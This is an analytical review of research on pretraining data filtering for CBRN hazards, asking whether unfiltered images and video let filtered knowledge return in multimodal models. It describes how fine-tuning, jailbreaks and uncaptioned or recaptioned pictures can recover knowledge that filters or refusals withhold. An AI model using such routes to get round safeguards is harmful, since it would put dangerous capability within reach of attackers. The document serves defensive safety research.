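# Does unfiltered visual training data undermine text-only hazard filtering?

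## Text filtering, visual training data and the two positions

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making an AI model. The developer collects a very large amount of text or other data, splits it into small units called tokens (in text, a word or part of a word), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve these predictions. The model learns facts in the process, because knowing some chemistry makes chemistry textbooks easier to predict, and nobody chooses those facts individually.

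Some of what a model learns in training may be hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A developer can let the model learn this knowledge and then train the model to withhold it, or remove it beforehand with a text filter, which scores written training data and removes what it classifies as hazardous. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, scored every document in a pretraining set for CBRN harm, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual words and phrases from documents that they otherwise kept.

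### Why absent knowledge is harder to extract

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a carefully written prompt (a "jailbreak") can sometimes extract it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. This easily removes the refusals. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which try to damage the knowledge itself after pretraining, but Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning reversed the unlearning.

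A jailbreak can't release knowledge of material that a model never saw. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that has no idea how to build a bomb, which is of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses a question. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology in the paper behind the article, also called *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford used medical text to compare filtering with unlearning. They fine-tuned several altered models until each predicted medical writing as well as an unfiltered model did. At their largest size, 1.8 billion weights, a model pretrained on data without medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. When the filter removed whole medical documents instead, the model needed only 1.5 times as many, so the advantage of filtering depends a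 good deal on the filter.

Even when filtering makes knowledge harder to extract, extracting it may still be easy. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model of about one billion weights after removing the most medical fifth of its training text. The model then needed roughly 100,000 tokens of biomedical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, compared with some 20 billion tokens of pretraining. Part of that gain probably came from learning the style of medical papers, since the test measured prediction rather than correct answers, but 100,000 tokens is still a tiny amount of text. Kyle O'Brien, first author on the biology study, has since become more guarded about what filtering can do for open-weight models. He writes that filtering does prevent learning but is insufficient alone, because an attacker can fine-tune the missing knowledge back in or paste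 it into the prompt (O'Brien, 2026).

### Stand-ins for weapons knowledge

Almost all of this research replaces real weapons knowledge with a proxy domain, a harmless or less harmful subject. A public test of weapons knowledge would give the material to anyone who downloaded it, and the models that academic groups can afford to train know too little about weapons for a filter to make a visible difference. Rathi and Radford chose medicine for the second reason, and treated biology as the neighbouring subject that a good filter should leave intact. Glarou and Jaggi used the same pair. A proxy also makes open publication easier, which EleutherAI gives as the reason it could be fairly transparent about its data and results.

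WMDP-Bio comes closer to testing hazardous knowledge itself. It is the biology part of a public multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry and described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio. The questions cover knowledge that precedes hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export control. The assumption is that a model without this knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge.

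A low score on WMDP-Bio therefore suggests that a model lacks what it would need to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous. As Li and colleagues point out, it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing, and they built harder subsets to get around this. Because the test is entirely in writing, it would mostly not measure what a model had learned from video about how a laboratory procedure looks when it goes well.

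### Pictures in the training data

A multimodal model trains on more than one kind of data, here text together with images or video. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) describes the leading systems as increasingly pretrained on text, vision and audio jointly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists images, audio and video among that model's pretraining data, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) specifies photographs, diagrams, illustrations and video clips. According to the same summary, Google's filtering of harmful content may extend beyond text, with pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material given as examples. The summary does not mention weapons-relevant science, but its list is open-ended, so the omission is little evidence that Google leaves such material unfiltered.

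A text filter can act on a picture only through words, such as a caption, the text around it, or perhaps writing in the image that software can read. It misses visual-only content, which is information that an image or video shows but that neither the accompanying text nor legible writing in the picture states. An example is a silent film of someone carrying out a technique, with a title that gives only the name of the laboratory.

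Whether a model learns anything from such material depends partly on how its designers feed pictures in. In the set-up that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the model receives image patches mixed with text, but training scores it only on the text it predicts. It therefore learns from a picture only so far as the picture helps it predict the words that follow, and it learns nothing if no words follow. Other designs don't have this limit. In *Apertus 1.5*, an open model from Swiss public institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) convert each picture into a string of codes from a vocabulary of 131,072, and the model learns to predict these codes just as it predicts words. Their first stage of multimodal training uses images without captions, which give a text filter nothing to check. The team considers training without captions an advantage because good captions are scarce.

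Machine-generated captions let a text filter screen video only in part. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) offer 13 million hours of open video for pretraining and generate descriptions for clips from it. A filter could check those descriptions, but it would miss anything in the clips that they leave out.

### The path in four links

For unfiltered pictures to undo a text filter, four things have to happen.

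1. Survival: hazardous visual-only content gets past the filter and into the training data.
2. Learning: the model takes that content into its weights.
3. Transfer: the model can use in a text answer what it learned from pictures.
4. Sufficiency: enough comes through to change what a user is able to do.

Cross-modal transfer means applying what was learned from one kind of data to another. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, devised a way to measure it in unified multimodal models, which both read and produce images. They invented facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. One concerned the jersey of a fictional "Arvenbrock". The training prompt named the jersey, but only the picture showed its number, 10. After training, the team asked for the number using text alone. Textual accessibility is the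 share of such facts that a model states correctly, and visual accessibility is the share that it draws correctly. A model with high visual but low textual accessibility has learned the facts but failed to transfer them to text.

The worry about text answers needs all four links, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly they thin the flow. Take the facts that a filter removed from the text. Let *v* be the fraction of them that pictures still show, *m* the fraction of those that the model learns, and *t* the fraction of what it learned that it can put into words. The fraction that returns in text answers is then

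*v* × *m* × *t*.

With made-up values of one half, one half and one tenth, 2.5 percent of the removed facts come back. If any of the three values is zero, none of the facts come back.

An experimenter would normally measure the result from test scores without knowing the separate factors. The useful quantity is the recovery fraction, the share of a filtered-out capability that unfiltered visual data restores. Suppose that a model scores *A* when the developer has filtered both its text and its pictures, *B* when only the text, and *C* when neither. The recovery fraction is

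(*B* − *A*) / (*C* − *A*).

If the three scores were 30, 35 and 50 percent, it would be a quarter.

That number alone does not establish sufficiency. Even a small recovery could matter a great deal if it included the one step that a would-be attacker could not work out, whereas facts that are easy to find with a web search could matter little, however many are recovered. Sufficiency also depends on who is asking, since an expert and a novice lack different knowledge.

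Some uses of a model do not require transfer. A unified model could draw something it cannot describe, and a model that only reads images might recognise something in a user's photograph and comment on it without being able to recall it from a written question. These uses still require survival, learning and sufficiency, but evidence that models are poor at putting pictures into words is no reason to worry less about them.

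### The two positions

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Modal Aphasia* that filtering only one kind of pretraining data could cause unsafe concepts to persist in a model's memory. They give the example of a developer who tries to keep nudity out of the training images by deleting every image whose caption refers to it. Explicit images with innocent captions remain, and the model may learn from them. The same reasoning applies directly to a diagram of something hazardous under a dull title, and as an explanation of how such material survives filtering, it is hard to dispute.

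The paper's experiment tested refusal training in a model that generates images, with no pretraining filter and no weapons knowledge involved. The researchers taught an open model to link pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in, with an obscure phrase, then trained it through text to refuse requests for such pictures. It refused 89 percent of requests in ordinary words but only 24 percent of those using the obscure phrase. The paper's main finding, which it calls "modal aphasia", is that models can draw a thing accurately and yet fail to describe it. That counts against the idea that a model could use what it learned from images to give hazardous answers in text.

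Models can sometimes learn from very little material, which adds to the concern. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents containing scraps of French, and that its developers could still get it to produce basic French. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might pick up dangerous capabilities from the few samples that a filter misses. They were writing about text, but missed images are also samples that a model could learn from.

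On the opposing view, hazardous visual-only content is too rare, or transfers too poorly, to restore much of what text filtering removes. This position has no named advocate, so the case for it has to draw on experiments done for other purposes. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues. Of the three models they trained on their invented facts, the best stated 20 percent correctly in text, where guessing would have given about 16 percent, although it drew 61 percent correctly. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, provides weaker support. Training four models on questions with pictures raised their accuracy on text-only questions by between 1 and 9 percentage points, and some of that gain may come from practice with the question format. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that vision-language models can attend to an image when given one, but do not seem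 to build an internal picture of a problem's visual structure that would help them when they have only text.

These results are about transfer under particular training methods, which can change. Li and colleagues and *A failure of Imagination* both propose extra training meant to improve transfer. A developer who wanted a more capable model would have good reason to adopt such training, even without thinking about weapons.

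There is less evidence for the claim that such content is rare. It is plausible, since so much technical knowledge circulates as written papers and protocols, but none of these experiments measured how much hazardous material remains in a real collection of images or video after its text is filtered. The filtering experiments don't settle the question either, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their biology study were text-only.

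## What the text-filtering studies tested and what they left out

Most of the public evidence for filtering comes from the study by O'Brien and colleagues and three others, all of which left out images. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported Anthropic's experiment with filtering CBRN material. Rathi and Radford filtered medical material. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, looked for a way to get the effect of a filter without discarding data. All four teams made a model worse at a chosen subject while keeping most of its other abilities. They differed widely in how they selected the material to remove and in how much the model lost.

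### How the filters pick out material

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training set in two stages. They first had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list key terms from the 24,453 documents on weapons-adjacent biology that accompany WMDP-Bio, then searched the whole training set for those terms. They kept any document with fewer than two of the terms without further checks, which covered about 92 percent of the pretraining documents. The rest went to a small text classifier based on ModernBERT, which they had trained on roughly 198,000 examples to tell weapons-relevant biology from ordinary biology and from general text. The whole procedure used less than 1 percent of the computing that went into training the model.

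Their strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term search caught, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Much of that must have been harmless biology, but the team preferred removing too much to missing something. Because the terms came from WMDP's own collection, they match the test's subject matter very closely, and a developer filtering real weapons knowledge without such a collection might do worse.

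Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate harmless examples by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of the same model without refusal training to generate harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) Running such a large model over an entire pretraining set would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

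When Chen and colleagues added the better classifier as a second step after the small one, the model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which they had compared the classifiers. If moving from synthetic prose to real web pages can cause this, it seems unwise to assume that a classifier tuned on prose will work on picture captions or on isolated labels that software has extracted from a diagram.

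Rathi and Radford filtered text more finely, so they needed labels for single tokens. They got these from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to recognisable topics. They identified 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would remove all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a smaller classifier that needed less compute, and it scanned FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

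The text-filtering studies tested two ways of handling flagged medical tokens, and the difference between them will matter for pictures. With "loss masking", the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. "Removal" also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model doesn't read them either.

### What the models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They chose that amount because it was enough for the unfiltered model to score 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, and they used the rest of their computing budget to train filtered versions. The clearest result came from a harder form of the test, which measures the probability a model assigns to each answer separately instead of presenting the four options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on it. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than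 the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models treated with Circuit Breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts how a model processes harmful material. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge.

The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as the post-training defences did. In this attack, the team fine-tuned each model on two passes through the WMDP-Bio documents, which came to about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens and took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. The filtered models could still use biological facts supplied in the prompt.

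The team acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little cost. They hope attackers will struggle to find good data. Building the WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000, and material on real weapons should be harder to assemble. But if scarce data protects a filtered model, a developer who leaves relevant pictures in a multimodal model's pretraining set may already have supplied some of that data.

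Chen and colleagues compared pairs of models, one trained on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with equal numbers of examples. At one setting of the filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, which looks wrong until one subtracts the 25 percent that blind guessing would score on four options. The share of above-chance performance that survived the filter is

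(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

so the filter removed about a third. The team gives each score an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the reduction could easily be anything from about 28 to 39 percent.

The filter caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge at this setting. Stricter settings mainly lowered scores in ordinary chemistry and biology. But the experiment was a limited test in one respect, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing on the subject being filtered. A repeat of the experiment with images added would have to detect a partial recovery within the 2.9-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. With the same measurement error, a recovery of one fifth of that gap would be about as large as the noise.

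Rathi and Radford's headline figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". They first trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted how well each predicted medical text against the computing used to train it. For each filtered model, they then found the point on that curve where an unfiltered model predicted medical text equally well. Their largest model with medical tokens removed, at 1.8 billion weights, matched an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both figures grew with model size across the range they tried, which started at 61 million weights.

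The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine the model learns from what the filter leaves in. It does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much training to restore the knowledge. Fine-tuning on concentrated medical text takes far less training than pretraining on ordinary web pages, as Glarou and Jaggi's 100,000 tokens illustrate.

Other tests also showed that the filtered models had little medical knowledge. They scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. On health questions like those people type into a search engine, the token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as unfiltered models, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. One wrong answer stated that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Performance fell slightly in biology and held steady in subjects outside biology and medicine.

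### Removing a module instead of the data

Filtering pretraining data produces a single model with fixed gaps in its knowledge, so a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to virologists but withhold it from everyone else has to pretrain two models. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio and some at Anthropic, designed GRAM ("gradient-routed auxiliary modules") to produce both versions in one training run.

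Each layer of their model contains a main block that is always on and a small extra block for each restricted subject. If *x* is the input to the layer, the output is the sum of the active blocks' outputs,

*m*₁E₁(*x*) + *m*₂E₂(*x*) + … ,

where each *m* is 1 if a block is switched on and 0 if it is off. When a batch of virology text comes up in training, the main block and the virology block work on it together. Training always adjusts the virology block, but adjusts the shared weights only some of the time (half of such batches, in the main experiment). Virology therefore accumulates mostly in its own block. Afterwards the developer can set that block's *m* to 0 and much of the knowledge goes with it.

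The team tested this with 16 billion tokens of web text, general scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. In a model of 800 million weights, switching off a block worked about as well as filtering and was about as resistant to fine-tuning on half a million tokens, while an unlearning method mostly failed to resist it. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five combinations the team compared would have taken five times as much compute. In a further series of models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed the restricted subjects more thoroughly as the models grew.

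The result most relevant to images in the four studies comes from a side experiment by Roland and colleagues that used no images. They hid the subject labels on half of the training data. An ordinary filter has to let unlabelled text through, so the model learned from whatever virology or nuclear physics that half contained. They measured how much knowledge was lost with a ratio that compares a model with an unfiltered one. A value of 1 on a restricted subject means that no knowledge was lost, and 0.5 means that the model does only as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through its training. With half the labels hidden, the filtered models scored 0.85, so they kept most of their knowledge of the subject, while GRAM scored 0.60.

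Unfiltered pictures are also relevant but unlabelled material, so this result suggests how badly a filter can do when it misses a large part of its target. The comparison is limited because the missed half was text of the same kind as the labelled half, and half is a very large share to miss. GRAM's advantage may not extend to pictures either. The team thinks that once the virology block has specialised, it attracts further learning from similar material even without a label, but nobody has checked whether a photograph of a virology experiment would count as similar.

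Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Explicit limits and silence

Only O'Brien and colleagues state explicitly that their study excludes images and video. The teams behind the other three studies don't discuss the subject.

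| Study | Training data | Model size (weights) | What the filter acts on | Position on images and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Web text, then a smaller set rich in instructive and specialist text | 6.9 billion | Whole documents | Explicit limit: "We only study unimodal" models. They propose multimodal models as future work |
| Chen and colleagues | An Anthropic pretraining set of undisclosed make-up | "Medium" | Whole documents | Silent |
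| Rathi and Radford | Educational web text | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Single tokens or whole documents | Silent in the main text on pictures as training data |
| Roland and colleagues | Web text, scientific papers and code | 50 million to 5 billion | Batches labelled by subject | Silent, including in the list of limitations |

O'Brien and colleagues list "unimodal" among their limitations, alongside the models' size and lack of instruction training, so they regard it as a reason for caution in applying their results. They also note that real biological risk may depend on abilities that a multiple-choice test cannot measure, such as multimodal reasoning.

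Silence about images is harder to interpret because it means different things in different papers. Rathi and Radford list their datasets, as do Roland and colleagues, so readers can see that the models trained on text. They just don't discuss what would change if the models had trained on something else. Rathi and Radford do bring up images in their discussion, but as a possible source of labelling techniques, since computer vision researchers have long had to work with rough labels. Chen and colleagues leave out more. They wrote for a company whose products accept images, yet they describe the pretraining set only as a collection of documents. Their post doesn't indicate whether those documents contained pictures or whether the classifier would have done anything about them.

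Researchers are aware of the question. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, including how to extend data curation "across languages, modalities, and data/model sizes". Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien also led the biology study. The paper's discussion of this problem covers the cost of filtering, its errors, the many languages of the internet and the possibility that larger models need more thorough filters, but it does not discuss modalities further.

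Elsewhere in the paper, Casper and colleagues give two examples of harmful training content: text with instructions for illegal acts, and images or videos of child sexual abuse. These examples match a common practice in which developers screen text for dangerous information and images for offensive or criminal content, so neither screen looks for images that contain dangerous information.

### Why text came first, and why the results do not carry over

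Starting with text was sensible because much explicit technical knowledge is written down and the available tests are also text. WMDP-Bio came with a set of documents that a team could use to build both a filter and an attack. Money was also short, and adding images would have raised the cost and complicated the comparison. With text alone, a team can train two models that differ in little except the filtered material and attribute the difference in scores to the filter.

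The text-filtering studies tested models that had no second source of the filtered knowledge. A text-only experiment can compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but it can't measure *B* in the recovery fraction, which is the score with filtered text and unfiltered pictures. Its results are therefore compatible with any recovery fraction from zero to one, and a larger text-only experiment would not narrow that range.

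The same difficulty applies to the encouraging trend with model size. Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the trend. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from unrelated text. Larger models improve more by learning the subject itself, which a filtered model cannot do from the general data. In a multimodal model, the general data would include the unfiltered pictures. Whether the model could learn the subject from them is uncertain, so the trend might continue, flatten or reverse.

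Rathi and Radford's two treatments of flagged tokens give a small clue about the effect of unfiltered images. With loss masking, the model reads medical words but isn't trained to predict them, which is much how image patches are treated in designs that never ask the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford worried that a model might still form useful internal representations of words it had only read, and their attack results fit that worry. The model that had never read the medical tokens had a 13-fold advantage over unlearning, compared with only 3-fold for the model trained with masked tokens. A model thus seems to retain something from material it only reads. However, words differ from image patches, and removing tokens also disrupts the surrounding sentences, so part of the difference may have another cause.

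Text filtering might instead protect a multimodal model better than feared, because it could remove the concepts the model needs to learn from pictures. A model that has read nothing about a technique may be unable to make sense of a film of it, much as a viewer who knows no chemistry sees only someone pouring liquids. None of the four experiments can test this either.

Some researchers have filtered images for a different purpose. *No Safe Dose* (2026) examines the unsafe images that image generators produce. In one experiment, a model was trained on about 1.5 million real web images, all of which the automatic image classifier LlavaGuard had passed as safe. It still produced unsafe images at a rate of 23.1 percent. Further training on only safe data raised the unsafe rate of every model in the comparison. By contrast, harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing biology knowledge in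 O'Brien and colleagues' models.

The two studies differ in what they tried to remove as well as in medium, so their different results don't show that filtering works on text but fails on images. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few specialised documents, than for general tendencies such as toxicity. An image generator might assemble an unsafe picture from harmless parts, but it could hardly assemble an unfamiliar laboratory method that way. If that is right, the results differ because of the subject matter rather than the medium, and a filter for pictures of technical procedures might work quite well. Testing this would require an experiment with technical images.

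### What developers disclose

Published research may lag behind what companies do in private, so this section also covers companies' own descriptions of their training data. The most specific is in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models trained on trillions of tokens of text and no images. OpenAI removed harmful content from that text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o.

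GPT-4o was a multimodal model, and OpenAI lists images, audio and video in its training data. The passage on pretraining in the gpt-oss card doesn't specify whether the CBRN filters examined those as well, a detail that wasn't needed because gpt-oss is a text-only model.

Researchers dispute whether the filters achieved anything even on text. When gpt-oss came out, some outside researchers saw no sign of a gap in its biology scores, including on virology questions, where an effective filter should have left one. Others replied that OpenAI had published too little about the filter to support a conclusion. Casper and colleagues later sided with the sceptics. They say that Wallace and colleagues, in a paper released with the model about deliberately fine-tuning it for harm, found the filtering ineffective. But they note that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how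 much computing the filter used, which makes it hard to compare this failure with successes elsewhere.

OpenAI's own tests do not establish that its filter worked. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might and concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability. But on most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the fine-tuned version without any special training. A low score could therefore reflect the general state of open models at the time rather than the effect of filtering. Comparisons with OpenAI's other models are also inconclusive, because some of those models may have been trained on data that had passed through the same filters. The clean test would compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, like the one Chen and colleagues trained.

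Most developers of open models disclose less than this. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten popular language and multimodal models released in 2025 and found some mention of safety-related data curation in six. The mentions ranged from a few sentences, for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some concerned only later stages of training, not the filtering of pretraining data. Among the image and video generators they checked, they found mentions only in the reports on FLUX and Wan2.x. They stress that developers may well take steps they do not report.

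The system cards of leading closed models mostly describe data filtering in general terms. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers to "rigorous filtering" and to classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content. Its one example is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor. The section does not mention CBRN or distinguish images from text. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 repeats the phrase about rigorous filtering. OpenAI attributes part of an improvement in GPT-6 Astra's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) to changes in the composition of the pretraining data. Improving alignment is a different goal from keeping weapons knowledge out.

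A second document on the same model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, gives a better idea of what a filter would have to cover. It describes a model that understands several kinds of input and answers in text, and a training corpus that includes audiovisual content and "text-bearing images" as well as written material. A text filter could in principle check the writing in those images, but nothing else in them.

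In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, documented in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is open to the public, and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic, the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two forms that differ in their safeguards.

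Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, filtering cannot account for any difference between them in biology. Any knowledge Mythos 5 contains from text or images is also in Fable 5, and the extra safeguards have to keep it from users. The identical weights do not show whether Anthropic removed the most dangerous material from the training data of both. The company reports that it used several methods of cleaning and filtering, "including deduplication and classification". That description would fit a classifier for CBRN documents, one that also examined images, or one that looked for something else.

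## What a text filter leaves behind in images and video

The way a developer stores pictures with their surrounding text largely determines which pictures survive a text filter. *OBELICS* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter model from 2022, was trained on 2.1 billion images with captions, 27 million videos with text, and 43 million web pages with their 185 million pictures left in place. Newer models also train on captions written by other models, and some train on data for generating images.

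*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes the usual recipe for open models that read images. A developer takes a finished language model and a finished image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) and trains the two together on images and text. If the developer filtered only the language model's original text, the images and captions added later go unchecked.

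### The routes into training

Captions from the web are mostly alt-text, the description that a page stores for people who can't see the picture. Laurençon and colleagues call it brief, approximate and often ungrammatical. If a filter rejects a caption, the developer normally drops the picture too, but a short caption gives the filter very little text to check. An eight-word caption will seldom contain the two listed terms needed to trigger O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search, and one that reads "Figure 3" will pass any text filter.

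Text filtering is better suited to whole web pages. The OBELICS collection has 141 million of them, containing 353 million images. The median page has one image and 677 tokens of text, which gives a filter text to work with. The OBELICS team manually checked 250 pages and judged that every image clearly related to the text on 90 percent of them. A filter that removes a page because of its text will therefore usually remove images related to that text.

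That only works if the filter removes the whole page. OBELICS removed some paragraphs individually, for instance those with too many words associated with adult content, and kept the rest of the page. A hazard filter built that way would delete the dangerous paragraph but keep its diagram, now surrounded by harmless text. Token-level filtering has the same weakness, because blanking out words and phrases would leave every illustration in place. A developer would need an extra rule, such as deleting any picture within some distance of a deleted word.

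Duplicate images are another problem. OBELICS removed images that appeared more than ten times but deliberately kept those that recurred less often, because the text around each copy tends to differ. This makes sense for training, but it means a text filter can remove a picture along with a technical article and miss a copy on a page that uses it as decoration.

With video, the filter reads the transcript. If a presenter names the materials and explains each step, the transcript contains plenty of text that the filter can detect, and rejecting it can also remove the footage if the developer treats the two as a unit. But people demonstrating something often say things like "keep going until it looks like this", which no filter for subject matter would catch. If a film has no speech, the filter can read only its title and description.

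Machine-written captions can create a new leak. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes them as standard in training image generators and releases new captions for about 490 million images. If the captioning model runs after the text filter, its captions are unfiltered and may put into words what the picture had only shown. Captioners also assert things the image does not support, which is why Oh and colleagues check captions against the image claim by claim. A captioner trained on unfiltered text could add the name or purpose of a technique that the image doesn't give, and the filtered model would then train on it as ordinary text.

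The fix is to run the text filter again after the last step that produces text. Captioning then helps. The captions that Oh and colleagues wrote average between 164 and 189 words, compared with 40 to 51 in two earlier public sets, so the filter has far more text to check than it would with alt-text.

Image generation models train on the same kind of image-text pairs, often from the same sources. About 325 million of the images that Oh and colleagues recaptioned come from DataComp, a collection of ordinary web images with their text. A text filter treats these pairs like any others. But training for image generation scores the model on the picture itself, which rewards learning details that no caption mentions.

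### Three tests of the definition

A careful text filter leaves behind visual-only content. This excludes legible writing, which software can extract and pass to the filter.

A text filter can reject a whole labelled diagram of an apparatus if the labels plainly name the subject. The drawing itself shows which parts connect, in what order, and at what relative size. This visual information gets through the filter when the labels are only numbers or abbreviations, with the key on another page. Text filtering can therefore handle most of the screening of labelled diagrams, provided that the labels are extracted first.

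A silent demonstration best fits the definition of visual-only. It shows how someone holds a tool, how fast they work and when they stop. Books may also describe some of this, but the demonstration still counts as visual-only because the definition applies to each item separately and the filter is supposed to have removed those books. The film may also show things that nobody has written down, which a text filter could not have removed.

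I would expect a photograph of a result to be the worrying case, but it turns out to be the weakest of the three.

A photograph of an experiment's result shows what the sample looks like, but not whether the experiment worked or what the experimenter did to the sample. Much of the photograph's usefulness therefore depends on text that explains it, such as a caption, and a text filter can often remove that text. Without it, the model learns only what the sample looks like, though it might still infer the meaning from similar, harmless photographs that do have explanations.

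### How much of it there is

Audits of image collections have mostly looked for other kinds of harm. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) examined the 558,000 captioned images used to pretrain LLaVA, an open model that takes images as input, in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*. They ran the image classifier LlavaGuard on the images, and a language model reviewed its written verdicts and confirmed 7,111 images as unsafe. Toxic-BERT, a text classifier, flagged 892 captions. Together, the two checks flagged 7,531 image-caption pairs, about 1.3 percent of the total, and the team removed them all.

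Of the 7,531 pairs the team removed, the caption check flagged 892. Only the image check flagged the other 6,639, so checking captions alone would have caught 12 percent of what the team removed. This is direct evidence that images flagged as harmful by an image classifier often have captions that a text classifier does not flag.

The miss rate is probably different for weapons-relevant science. Toxic-BERT detects insults, threats and obscenity, and a violent photograph can easily have an inoffensive caption. A CBRN filter detects subject matter, which a caption is more likely to mention. The team also left human review of the flags to future work, so some of the 6,639 may be false alarms.

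The 1.3 percent figure can't be applied to hazardous techniques either. Images of them are presumably much rarer than nudity and violence, which are common on the web and which most people recognise at a glance. Only a specialist may be able to tell a hazardous technique from other laboratory work. LlavaGuard's nine categories include weapons and criminal planning but nothing specific to CBRN, so Kanjula and colleagues did not measure how much CBRN material the collection held.

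Small inspections usually miss rare material. The OBELICS team saw no pornographic or similarly explicit images in the 250 pages they inspected, but with a sample of that size the true share could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or 1.7 million pages. If one in a million images in OBELICS showed something hazardous, the collection would contain about 350 such images, and an inspector who looked at 250 random pages would almost certainly see none.

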